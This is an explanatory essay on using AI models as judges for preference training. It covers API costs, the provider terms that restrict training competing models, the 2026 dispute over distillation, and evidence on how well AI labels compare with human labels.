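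A company with a popular product can collect such pairs from its own users. In Lambert's example, ChatGPT offered him two answers to the same prompt, but they were so similar that his choice would have given little evidence of which was better. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request and trains on users' selections. Other companies may use these choices for training or only to compare models. Either way, they avoid paying annotators and waiting for a vendor, and the answers come from a current model.

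Collecting comparisons from a product's users works only if there are many of them. Suppose a product offers two answers in one out of a hundred conversations, and half of the users who see them choose one. The product would need about 50 million conversations a week to collect as many comparisons as the last weekly batch for Llama 2. A start-up with 10,000 conversations a week would collect 50.

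Users may also prefer answers that agree with them, since the person choosing normally wrote the prompt. Lambert lists this bias as an open question and credits it to the researcher John Schulman. A company can avoid it by paying annotators to judge answers to prompts they didn't write, but that rules out most longer conversations, which need an immediate choice before they can continue.

A company that collects preferences from its users can also only ask about answers it is willing to show them. For the safety part of the Llama 2 data, Meta told its annotators to write prompts that would provoke bad behaviour, and in 35% of those comparisons both answers were unsafe. Meta could hardly have collected these comparisons from the public.

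## What did AI feedback through an API cost, and when was that too much?

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could compare two short summaries for about six cents, less than a tenth of what a commercial labelling service would have charged. Prices have fallen a lot since then. But one training project can need hundreds of thousands or even millions of judgements, and several research groups chose a weaker model as the judge or ran fewer experiments because of the API bill.

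The whole bill is the price of one request multiplied by the number of requests:

cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × passes × criteria × items

An item is whatever the judge has to assess, usually a pair of answers. A pass is one reading of the item. Many developers pay for two passes, the second with the answers in swapped order, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. Criteria are qualities such as honesty or helpfulness, and they multiply the number of requests only if the developer sends a separate one for each. The cost formula in *SP^2DPO* (2026), a method in which language models grade existing preference pairs, also multiplies by the number of judge models, the number of differently worded prompts that each judge receives, and an allowance for failed requests. With three equally expensive judges and two wordings, each item costs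 six times as much as with one judge and one wording.

### Six cents or 67

The six-cent figure comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, in which researchers at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback. Each item was a Reddit post with two summaries. With the instructions, it came to 830 input tokens on average, and the judge wrote an explanation of 61 tokens. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, so one pass cost

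830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.0286

The researchers used two passes in swapped order, which makes $0.057, and rounded this to six cents.

The paper estimated that a human comparison cost 67 cents, using the list price of Google Cloud's labelling service. Nobody measured how long the comparisons took or what the annotators earned. The service charged between $90 and $129 to classify 1,000 units of text, each 50 words long, or about 11 cents a unit at the midpoint. A post with its two summaries averaged 304 words, just over six units. By this estimate, GPT-4 was almost 12 times cheaper than people, but it would have been only about six times cheaper than the 36 cents that Bansal and colleagues paid for a comparison on Mechanical Turk.

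The AI price is hypothetical too. The researchers used PaLM 2, one of Google's own models, as the judge and used GPT-4's price to estimate what an outside customer would pay. In each pass, the judge wrote an explanation, then received the original prompt again with the explanation and made its choice. An API customer who copied this procedure at full price would pay for the 830 tokens twice, and a comparison would cost about 11 cents. Asking for the explanation and the choice in one reply avoids the extra charge.

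Sampling 16 explanations in each order and averaging the results lowered the judge's agreement with human choices from 78.0% to at most 76.2%. At GPT-4's price, those 32 passes would have cost 91 cents, more than the human comparison.

Using a shorter prompt to save money can also make the trained model worse. A brief prompt that asked only for the better summary gave 76.1% agreement, against 78.0% for a detailed prompt that also asked for an explanation. Despite this small difference, when the researchers trained a model on each set of labels, people preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt's model 59% of the time.

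### A dataset for about $25,000

UltraFeedback is one of the most reused AI feedback datasets. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built it, as described in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, to give open-source developers a large supply of preference data. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four answers on one criterion per request, with a short reason for each score. It also wrote a critique and an overall score from 1 to 10 for each answer, using a separate request each time. At eight requests per prompt, that makes about 512,000 requests.

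The bill below is an estimate based on the average lengths that Cui and colleagues report: 185 tokens for a prompt, 305 for an answer and 143 for a critique. The prices are those in the Google example. The other numbers are assumptions: 400 tokens of instructions for a scoring request, 250 for a critique request, 50 for each score with its reason, and seven for the overall score.

| Request | Number of requests | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one request | Total |
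|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score four answers on one criterion | 256,000 | 1,805 | 200 | 6.6 cents | $16,900 |
| Write a critique of one answer | 256,000 | 740 | 150 | 3.1 cents | $8,000 |

The total is about $25,000, or about $30,000 if the instructions were twice as long as assumed. Neither figure includes the cost of generating the answers.

UltraFeedback cost about $25,000 and contains about 340,000 pairs, so each pair cost roughly seven cents. The same number of human comparisons at 36 cents each would have cost $122,000. But $25,000 is still a large sum for a university group. Cui and colleagues cite time and budget as the reason they included only single prompts, without follow-up questions.

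*UltraFeedback* showed GPT-4 four answers at once to make its scores more consistent, but this also saved money. *Tuna* (2023), which had GPT-4 rank four answers together, gives cost as a reason. Comparing four answers two at a time takes six requests instead of one, and more if the verdicts are circular. With UltraFeedback's average lengths and the assumed instructions, six pairwise requests would use 7,170 input tokens, compared with 1,805 for one request containing all four answers.

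As with human data, a developer may want to discard some of the labels it has paid for. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) trained one model on all 63,000 pairs in a version of UltraFeedback and another on only the 42,000 pairs in which the preferred answer scored at least one point higher out of ten. The second model did better, winning 11.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.6% for the first. Dropping a third of the pairs raises the cost of each remaining pair by half.

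A public dataset spreads its cost over everyone who uses it. But UltraFeedback's answers come from 2023 models, and a developer who wants on-policy data has to pay for new judgements. *Direct Nash Optimization* took UltraFeedback's prompts, had the model in training answer them, and paid for GPT-4 Turbo to judge the new answers. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method with other models and with GPT-4o as the judge.

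### Judging every answer during training

A developer can limit its API bill by buying a fixed set of AI judgements and training a reward model on them, but the reward model goes out of date as training proceeds. The Google researchers therefore also tested direct RLAIF, in which the AI judge scores every answer during reinforcement learning. The judge doesn't have to be retrained, but a developer using one through an API must pay for another request for every answer.

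Suppose a training run has 500 steps, and in each step the model writes eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, for a total of four million answers. If scoring one answer cost as much as a single pass in the Google example, scoring them all would cost $114,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price, or $228,000 with two passes per answer. The developer would have to pay again for a second run with different settings, because the model would write different answers.

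Google's researchers used the smallest of their PaLM 2 judges for direct RLAIF to save computation, even though their own company owned the model. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those of a model trained in the usual way, with a reward model based on the same small judge's labels.

*Direct Nash Optimization* trains a model in rounds. In each round, the model answers a large batch of prompts, GPT-4 Turbo scores the answers, and training continues on the resulting pairs. In the smaller experiments, the model wrote five answers to each prompt and GPT-4 Turbo supplied a sixth. The largest experiment had six rounds of roughly 100,000 prompts. If it also used six answers per prompt, GPT-4 Turbo would have had about 3.6 million answers to score. The paper describes the time and cost as very high. Labeling errors could raise both further, because they carry over into later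 rounds and can only be fixed by repeating the work from the round where they began.

Scoring fewer answers to each prompt may save much of this money with little loss of quality. Tsai and colleagues varied the number of answers their model wrote to each prompt from one to seven, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. GPT-4o supplied one more answer to each prompt, so the judge scored two answers at the lowest setting and eight at the highest. They ran each setting only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

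### Weaker judges and smaller experiments

In 2024, Bansal and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the judge because it was affordable. By their account, its output tokens cost a fiftieth as much as GPT-4's. They collected about 50,000 comparisons for $100, or a fifth of a cent each. Each comparison took two requests, and they recorded a tie if the verdicts contradicted each other. The same work would have cost about $5,000 with GPT-4, if its input tokens were also 50 times as expensive. With the Mechanical Turk workers, at 36 cents a comparison, it would have cost $18,000. GPT-3.5 was similarly cheap in *HRLAIF*, at ¥0.32 for a prompt with nine answers.

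Other researchers kept the stronger judge but used it less. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), which studies models that tell users what they want to hear, found GPT-4 the most reliable at deciding which of two pieces of feedback was more positive. One experiment cost $300 at about four cents a request. That is about 7,500 requests, or 3,750 assessments, because each assessment was run in both orders. The cost limited the number and size of the experiments. $300 is a small expense for a company, but it adds up for researchers who want to repeat an experiment with ten models or a dozen settings.

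Putting several items in one request also saves money, especially when the items are short. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024) used GPT-4 to look for violent language in posts from an online forum. The instructions took about 500 tokens and an average post only 50, so sending posts one at a time meant paying for the instructions with every post. By the paper's calculation, putting 50 posts in each request reduced the cost of labelling 33,028 posts from $180 to $20.

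Sharing instructions saves less on comparisons because each one contains more text of its own. In the Google example, the post and summaries account for about 405 of the 830 input tokens. If 50 comparisons shared one set of instructions, the input bill would fall by about half, provided the quality of the judgments didn't drop.

### When judging costs more than answering

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that having a language model compare two answers can cost more than having it write one, because the judge has to read the prompt and both answers. People usually find comparing easier than writing.

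At GPT-4's 2023 prices, comparing two answers could cost more than writing one. UltraFeedback's prompts average 185 tokens and its answers 305, so a model reads 795 tokens to compare two answers and needs to write only one token. Without instructions, this cost 2.4 cents, the same as writing an answer, because output tokens cost twice as much as input tokens. Adding 400 tokens of instructions for the judge raised the cost to 3.6 cents. Repeating the comparison with the answers in swapped order brought the total to 7.2 cents, three times the cost of writing an answer. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, one comparison with instructions would be slightly cheaper than writing an answer, but two would still be more expensive.

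A developer with a fixed budget could buy GPT-4's answers and train its model to imitate them, instead of buying GPT-4's judgements. Sharma and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts. One group of models learned from GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The other learned from GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of them and from GPT-4's judgements on the rest. Imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better for every base model they tried, even though GPT-4 also judged the final test. When the second group started with GPT-4's answers instead of GPT-3.5's, the judgements added little.

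*Direct Nash Optimization* reports the opposite result for a model that had already learned from many example answers. Training it further to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers helped less than training it on pairs. The two results are compatible if judgements become more valuable once a model has learned most of what it can from imitation. Sharma and colleagues also expect judgements to help more when the model being trained sometimes writes better answers than its teacher. For a weaker model, buying comparisons before good example answers may waste money.

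### Lower prices, longer reasoning

GPT-4 input cost $30 per million tokens in 2023 and $10 by early 2024, the price used in *Close to Human-Level Agreement*. *CAT* (2025) gives the official price of GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Some newer judges are much cheaper. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses deepseek-v4-flash to give feedback on a model's attempts at simulated household tasks during training. A training step with 128 attempts uses about 0.9 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens, and costs roughly 20 cents at list price. The paper estimates that a 200-step run costs $40, but the actual cost would be lower because the judge read only failed attempts, which became rarer as the model improved. Assuming output tokens cost twice as much as input tokens, the list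 prices would be about $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.31 per million output tokens.

The table applies these prices to the Google example, with 830 input tokens and two passes per comparison. It also shows the cost when the judge writes only a one-token verdict and when it writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning first.

| Judge and year of price | Input / output price per million tokens | 61-token explanation | Verdict only | 2,000 tokens of reasoning |
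|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | $30 / $60 | 5.7 cents | 5.0 cents | 29 cents |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | $2.50 / $10 | 0.54 cents | 0.42 cents | 4.4 cents |
| deepseek-v4-flash, 2026 | $0.15 / $0.31 (estimated) | 0.03 cents | 0.03 cents | 0.15 cents |

At GPT-4o's price, a comparison with a short verdict costs 0.42 cents, about a fourteenth of the original 5.7 cents. Adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning raises the cost to 4.4 cents, which cancels three quarters of the saving. Reasoning is expensive partly because the output price has fallen only to a sixth of its 2023 level, while the input price has fallen to a twelfth. At GPT-4's 2023 price, a comparison with this much reasoning would have cost 29 cents, as much as the crowdworker's judgement at $18 an hour.

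GPT-4o isn't designed to reason at this length, so bills from newer models are a useful check. *Optimas* (2026), a system that uses language models to speed up programs for high-performance computers, reports a GPT-5 bill of $9.83 for 773,000 input and 910,000 output tokens. A comparison made in two passes, each with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, uses about 4,000 output tokens, so the same output would cover about 227 comparisons. These would need less input than Optimas did, so each would cost at most 4.3 cents. A similar calculation from its bill for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gives at most 7.3 cents. With either model, a carefully reasoned comparison could cost about as much as GPT-4's brief one did in 2023.

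The cost of the run with four million answers therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge. With one pass per answer and the same 830 input tokens, GPT-4o would cost about $8,300 with short verdicts and $88,000 with 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. At its estimated price, deepseek-v4-flash would cost about $500 with short verdicts and $3,000 with reasoning.

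## What restricts API feedback besides its price?

By 2026, a developer can get a short verdict from a cheap hosted model for a few hundredths of a cent, but training on that verdict may breach the provider's terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models, and a general-purpose assistant is the most obvious example. The providers also control how fast a customer can send requests and from which countries, how much of a model's reasoning the customer sees, and when a model is withdrawn.

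### What the contracts forbid

The rules on training are in the contracts that API customers accept: OpenAI's services agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

| Company | What a customer may not do | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services | Models that mainly classify or organise data, if the customer doesn't distribute or sell them; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its services |
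| Anthropic | Access the services to build a competing product, including by training competing models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google | Use the services to develop models that compete with them | None |

The OpenAI wording dates from May 2025. The current edition is dated 1 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. OpenAI's consumer terms still contain the same ban. Google changed its terms in June 2026, but ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* (2026) records only new wording about product features. Google's terms were stricter in March 2023, when its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) banned using its services to develop any machine learning model, competing or not.

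None of the three clauses defines competition. A commercial chatbot plainly competes with ChatGPT, unlike a model that sorts invoices. It is less clear whether a university group competes if it trains a small assistant and gives it away. The group earns nothing, but people could use its assistant instead of a paid API.

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* offers the most guidance. Customers may use outputs to train tools for tasks such as sentiment analysis, content categorisation and summarisation, but not general-purpose chatbots or models designed for open-ended text generation. This restriction covers most instruction-tuned models, and the guidance makes no exception for free or academic ones.

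### Does a score count as output?

Anthropic defines outputs as the responses its services generate, and OpenAI's definition is just as broad. Neither definition excludes short responses, so a score or a judgement as short as the letter "A" is also output. The definition hardly matters under Anthropic's and Google's clauses, because they restrict how customers use the whole service.

Using an API model to score a chat model's answers during reinforcement learning is the clearest case of using the service to develop another model, because the scores determine how the chat model changes. Buying a file of comparisons and training on it with DPO also counts. All three contracts forbid both uses if the chat model competes with the provider's.

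OpenAI's agreement makes an exception for models that classify data, which a customer may train but not share. A separate reward model arguably qualifies because it only scores answers, though publishing it, as academic groups often do, would forfeit the exception. The customer would also normally use the reward model to train an assistant, and the agreement doesn't make clear whether OpenAI's output has then helped to "develop" the assistant. A cautious developer would assume that it has, since otherwise an intermediate step would be enough to get around the ban.

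Lambert raises a similar puzzle in *The distillation panic*, a 2026 post on his newsletter Interconnects. In his example, a developer uses a GPT model's output to train a small model that converts PDFs to text, uses the small model to produce a large amount of data, and trains a third model from scratch on that data. Lambert asks whether the third model is distilled from GPT but doesn't answer.

Anthropic's guidance on this point seems inconsistent. It first requires written permission to train any AI model, then permits training models that don't compete. It also prohibits using outputs as "training targets", the results a model learns to reproduce. Yet it lists sentiment analysis as a permitted use, and a sentiment classifier trained on Claude's labels has those labels as its targets.

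For preference data, the meaning of "training target" could matter. A reward model learns to reproduce Claude's choices, so those choices are its targets. An assistant trained with DPO learns to favour one of its own answers over another, not to write Claude's text. That distinction might help someone building a summarisation tool, but not someone building a general chatbot, because Anthropic prohibits that separately.

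Developers can also use an API model only for evaluation. For example, a developer might train an assistant only on human comparisons, then use an API model to compare it with last month's version. If the developer only publishes the result, no model has been trained on the API's output. If the developer uses the results to decide which of five versions to release, the API has influenced development, though not training. A provider could object to this second use, because the clauses use the words "develop" or "build" rather than just "train". However, none of them mentions evaluation, and public benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2.0 routinely use an API model as the judge.

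### Who takes the risk?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts both give customers ownership of the output they pay for, but still restrict training on it. Someone who downloads a public dataset of API judgements may never have accepted the provider's contract, but the publisher has. Anthropic also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, so posting 100,000 of Claude's judgements for others to train on could be a breach even if the publisher doesn't train a model.

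Both companies can suspend a customer that breaks the rules, and Anthropic can do so if it reasonably believes the customer has broken them. OpenAI can also claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, for a breach of its restrictions. The agreement generally caps liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for wilful misconduct. For a group that spent $25,000 on judgements, losing access halfway through a project might be a bigger risk than the damages.

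Providers have rarely enforced these terms. Lambert recalls in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that academics and open-model developers worried a great deal about them in 2022 and 2023, but he knows of no action against a smaller developer. Before the accusations of 2026, he could name only one prominent case in which a provider restricted corporate accounts. A large company still has good reason to be careful, because it has more to lose and is a more obvious competitor.

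### What open-weight licences allow

A developer can avoid the API terms by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The licence then determines what the developer may do with the model's judgements, and licences differ widely.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's output to improve any other large language model. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, released in 2024, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and expressly allowed distillation. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI added a condition to the MIT licence that very large commercial products must display the model's name. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is also permissive, so a developer may train a competing assistant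 on judgements from gpt-oss but not from OpenAI's API.

Commercial developers use this freedom. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, began the supervised fine-tuning of its Inkling model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It contrasts this with GPT and Claude, whose terms prohibit using their output this way. Lambert says that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are also largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Both examples mainly involve generated text, but a permissive licence also covers scores.

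A licence also gives the developer more certainty over time. Apache 2.0 is explicitly irrevocable, whereas Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice. If another company hosts the open-weight model, that company's terms apply too.

### Speed, location and missing information

Even a developer with full permission depends on how the provider runs its service.

Rate limits cap the number of requests or tokens a customer can send in a given time, and OpenAI forbids customers to work around them. At 1,000 requests a minute, a developer who sends one request per comparison can label a fixed set of 50,000 comparisons in 50 minutes. In a reinforcement learning run with 8,000 new answers per step, scoring at the same rate takes eight minutes per step, or almost three days over 500 steps. The developer's machines may be idle for much of that time. Rate limits therefore mainly hinder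 projects that need API feedback during training.

Regional exclusions bar affected developers from any use of an API, even for a narrow classifier or an evaluation. OpenAI and Google allow access only from the countries they support. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

Providers also often withhold the reasoning a model writes before answering. Lambert says that OpenAI doesn't expose it by default and that Google began hiding Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. A project that only needs labels loses little, since it can train on the verdicts alone, though it will find it harder to work out why one was wrong. The loss is greater for a team that wants to train its own judge to reason before deciding, because the hidden reasoning is what it would most like to use as training examples.

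APIs also tend to leave out token probabilities. A language model writes each token after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Knowledge distillation, in the original technical sense, trains a student model to match those probabilities, and Lambert points out that API models don't expose enough information for this. Today, "distillation" usually means training a student on the text another model writes.

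Token probabilities would also be useful for preference labels. Two judges might both print "A" when one gives A a 55% chance of being the better answer and the other gives it 99%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those probabilities correspond to reward differences of 0.2 and 4.6, but the developer can't tell from the printed letter whether the judge found the answers nearly equal. The developer can estimate the probability by sending the same request repeatedly and counting the verdicts, but 100 requests would cost 100 times as much and still leave a typical error of about five percentage points around the 55%. Some APIs have returned probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which is enough for a one-letter verdict. An open-weight model on the developer's own machines provides the probabilities for all tokens.

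The last technical problem is that providers change and retire models. OpenAI may update its services at any time, but must notify customers if an update materially reduces what the services can do. Anthropic may end a customer's contract with 30 days' notice, without giving a reason. Losing a judge model hardly matters to a company that needs one dataset for one product and already has its labels, but a researcher who wants to check those labels needs the original model. For example, UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores will remain available for download after OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4 version that produced them, but nobody will be able to repeat the scoring.

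Model retirement also affects anyone who wants to enlarge an old dataset. The replacement judge may be stricter, giving a 5 to an answer the old model would have scored 7, and the combined dataset would then mix two standards. If a judge supplies rewards during training, an update to it could change those rewards from one day to the next. A developer with an open-weight judge can keep the exact weights and settings and get nearly the same results years later.

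### The 2026 dispute over distillation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using Claude to improve their own models, in violation of its terms and regional restrictions. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all through accounts it called fraudulent. It said it had identified each company with high confidence, partly from data attached to the requests. These are Anthropic's own claims, and the post doesn't include the underlying records or replies from the companies. Lambert recounts that OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models.

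Anthropic alleges in its post that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. According to the post, Claude scored answers against a rubric, a written set of criteria, and so served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't make this claim about Moonshot or MiniMax. The allegation suggests that Anthropic thinks its terms can prohibit competitors from using Claude's judgements as well as from copying its text. But Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in DeepSeek's country, so the accusation doesn't show whether grading alone would be a breach.

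In his February post, Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges a negligible contribution to its next model and guesses that a small team was experimenting. He also considers it extremely unlikely that Claude was scoring answers in a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. The small number of exchanges supports this view, since a run with 8,000 answers per step would use up 150,000 scores in fewer than 19 steps.

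However, they would be enough to train a separate reward model. NVIDIA trained one on comparisons from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset less than a third that size. Anthropic doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's exchanges involved grading, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek collected that much feedback.

In August, Lambert's *How distillation is used today* disputed the technology analyst Ben Thompson's claim that distillation was happening during reinforcement learning and becoming more important. Lambert argues that graders in reinforcement learning are messy and wouldn't improve the model much, and that the strongest models are too expensive for the job. He thinks distillation matters mainly in supervised fine-tuning, and that it contributes a shrinking share of the final performance as developers do more reinforcement learning.

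He takes the other two companies' use more seriously. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. That could meaningfully improve a model. But teams have often found that a stronger teacher makes the student worse, and reinforcement learning still requires the student to generate its own answers, which takes most of the computing power. This last objection applies more to copied text than to feedback, since an outside model can score the student's own answers.

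Another researcher, Beren (2026), reaches a similar conclusion in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He says output from frontier models gives a new reasoning model a very useful start, but Chinese progress wouldn't slow much without it. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the technology writer Kevin Xu expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies. These are informed opinions rather than measurements. Lambert and Anthropic also have an interest in the outcome. Lambert's team trains models partly on other models' output, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

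Lambert also objects to the phrase "distillation attacks". In *The distillation panic*, he argues that the offence is abusing an API to get information the provider meant to withhold, rather than distillation itself, and that the phrase will make ordinary research look criminal. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. American companies distil their competitors' models too. During the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk said that AI companies generally distil one another, and answered "Partly" when pressed for a yes.

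The official response has come mostly from Washington. By the time *The distillation panic* was published, a bill had advanced out of a congressional committee, an executive order had called for action, and Congress was scrutinising American companies that build on Chinese models. In China, a memo from Fudan University (2026) describes the controversy as part of an American effort to keep access to frontier AI in line with US interests.

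Lambert fears that new rules would harm American academics and small companies more than the Chinese developers they target. Even without banning Chinese open-weight models, a law could cause this harm by creating enough legal uncertainty to stop people using them. He estimates that widely adopted replacements would take more than six months to build. A developer that had switched to a Chinese open-weight judge to avoid the API terms would then need to find another.

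## Is AI feedback as good as human feedback?

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, people usually liked models trained on AI feedback about as much as models trained on human feedback. But one widely used AI judge did little better than chance at marking mathematics, and several tended to favour long answers or whichever answer came first. An overall average can hide such faults, because a judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still get most questions of one kind wrong. People can also like a model just as well when it was trained using a judge that agrees with them less often.

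The judges in these experiments were models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Newer models have since replaced them, so the percentages below are historical.

### How often judges agree with people

The simplest test is to give an AI judge and several people the same comparisons and count how often they choose the same answer. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran this test while building *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that lets researchers try out training methods on cheap AI judgements before paying for human ones. Their judge was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, of which five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Each had its own prompt, and two had instructions to prefer long or short answers.

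The team hired 16 crowdworkers who had passed a test, at $300 per 1,000 judgements. The simulated pool cost $12 per 1,000. It agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single person and 68% for the best GPT-4 prompt used alone.

Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4 in a similar way after building UltraFeedback. Three students judged 400 comparisons and could declare a tie, so random choices would have agreed 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed more often, 68.6% of the time, with the students' majority vote, which removes some of each student's quirks.

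In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the AI judge agreed with human annotators on 78% of comparisons. People agree with each other on an estimated 73% to 77% of comparisons in the same dataset of summaries, but the judge's test was easier because Google's researchers had first removed the comparisons on which the annotators weren't confident.

Agreement rates also don't distinguish a judge that makes random errors from one that repeats the same error. Dubois and colleagues tested for this by collecting several votes on each comparison. A GPT-4 vote differed from the majority of GPT-4's other votes about 10% of the time, while a person's vote differed from the majority of other people's about 35% of the time. Although GPT-4 was much more consistent, the majority of four GPT-4 votes still differed from the majority of four people on 33% of comparisons. Some of that gap is human error, because a majority of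 four people can be wrong. The rest is a real difference in judgement, and more GPT-4 votes would do little to reduce it because they would mostly be the same.

Such differences can cancel out in an average. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 and the students compare their trained model with older OpenAI models on three benchmarks. The trained model's average win rate was 67.3% in GPT-4's judgments and 64.3% in the students', but GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than the students' on one benchmark and almost 15 points higher on another.

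### Do AI labels train equally good models?

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested the quality of the trained models, which may matter more to a developer than whether the AI judge agrees with people on every comparison. Google's researchers trained one small model with human labels and another with labels from a much larger PaLM 2 model, then asked people to assess both.

For summaries, people preferred the model trained on human labels to the starting model 73% of the time, and the model trained on AI labels 71% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. Neither difference was statistically significant. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on conversation.

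AI labels did better than human labels on a third task, responding safely to harmful requests. People rated 88% of the resulting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. This happened even though the judge had agreed with the human labels for this task at most 72% of the time, possibly because some of the disagreements were mistakes by the human labellers.

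Agreement was an unreliable guide in another experiment too. When the researchers replaced the large judge for summaries with the smallest PaLM 2 model, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. People still preferred the trained model to the starting model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% achieved with the large judge. A reward model trained on many noisy labels can average out much of the noise. The same researchers also compared a short prompt with a detailed one. Agreement differed by only two points, but there was a clear preference for one of the trained models. With so few experiments, it's hard to predict how much a given loss of agreement will matter.

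Dubois and colleagues found an advantage for human labels in a broader test, which used general instructions rather than one narrow task. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. People then compared its answers with Davinci003's:

| Training of the Llama model | Share of comparisons won, according to people |
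|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers only | 44% |
| PPO with GPT-4's labels | 50% |
| PPO with human labels | 55% |

GPT-4's labels therefore gave about half the improvement that human labels did. The sampling error on each figure is just under two points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The people who judged the results came from the same small pool as those who labelled the training data, which may have favoured the human labels. The experiment also compared equal numbers of labels rather than equal spending. The $3,000 spent on human labels would have bought 250,000 judgements from the simulated pool.

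The benefit of human labels can also be mostly limited to predicting more labels of the same kind. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores, and it predicted people's choices correctly 66.8% of the time on average across four human preference datasets. Adding training data from three of those datasets raised the average to 71.0%, but accuracy on the fourth, which supplied no training data, barely changed, from 65.1% to 65.2%.

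### Was the judge just better than the teacher?

When a model improves after training on AI feedback, the judging may not be the cause. Sharma and colleagues noticed that popular open-source projects first trained their models to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 is the stronger model, and a developer could have used it in the first stage by having it write the example answers.

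In the team's experiments, AI feedback improved most models that had first been trained on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than ten percentage points. But training models to imitate GPT-4 worked at least as well, and GPT-4's feedback then added little. The same was true of Claude. The team concluded that open-source developers may have overestimated the value of AI feedback.

A small simulation illustrates how this could happen even with a perfect judge. Sharma and colleagues imagined a prompt with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers typically ranked around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitated 500,000 of the teacher's answers. The other learned from 500,000 correctly judged pairs of the student's own answers, according to the rule

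new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where β limits how far the student may move from its starting point. Here it was 0.1. The rule multiplies the probability of good answers, but an answer the student almost never gives stays rare even after a large multiplication, and the student's pairs contained few excellent answers to learn from. Imitation won, although the judge had made no mistakes. With a better student, or one that explored more widely, the result could have been the reverse.

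The researchers don't extend their criticism to human feedback, because people can recognise better answers than they can write. GPT-4, by contrast, can easily write good answers in bulk.

The evidence for this critique has an important weakness, because the GPT-4 evaluator may have favoured models trained to imitate GPT-4. Those models learn to write like GPT-4, and Dubois and colleagues found that model judges tend to rate answers from their own model more highly. The researchers thought the evaluation gave AI feedback an advantage, since the same model judged both the training comparisons and the final test. Human evaluation of the same models could have settled the question.

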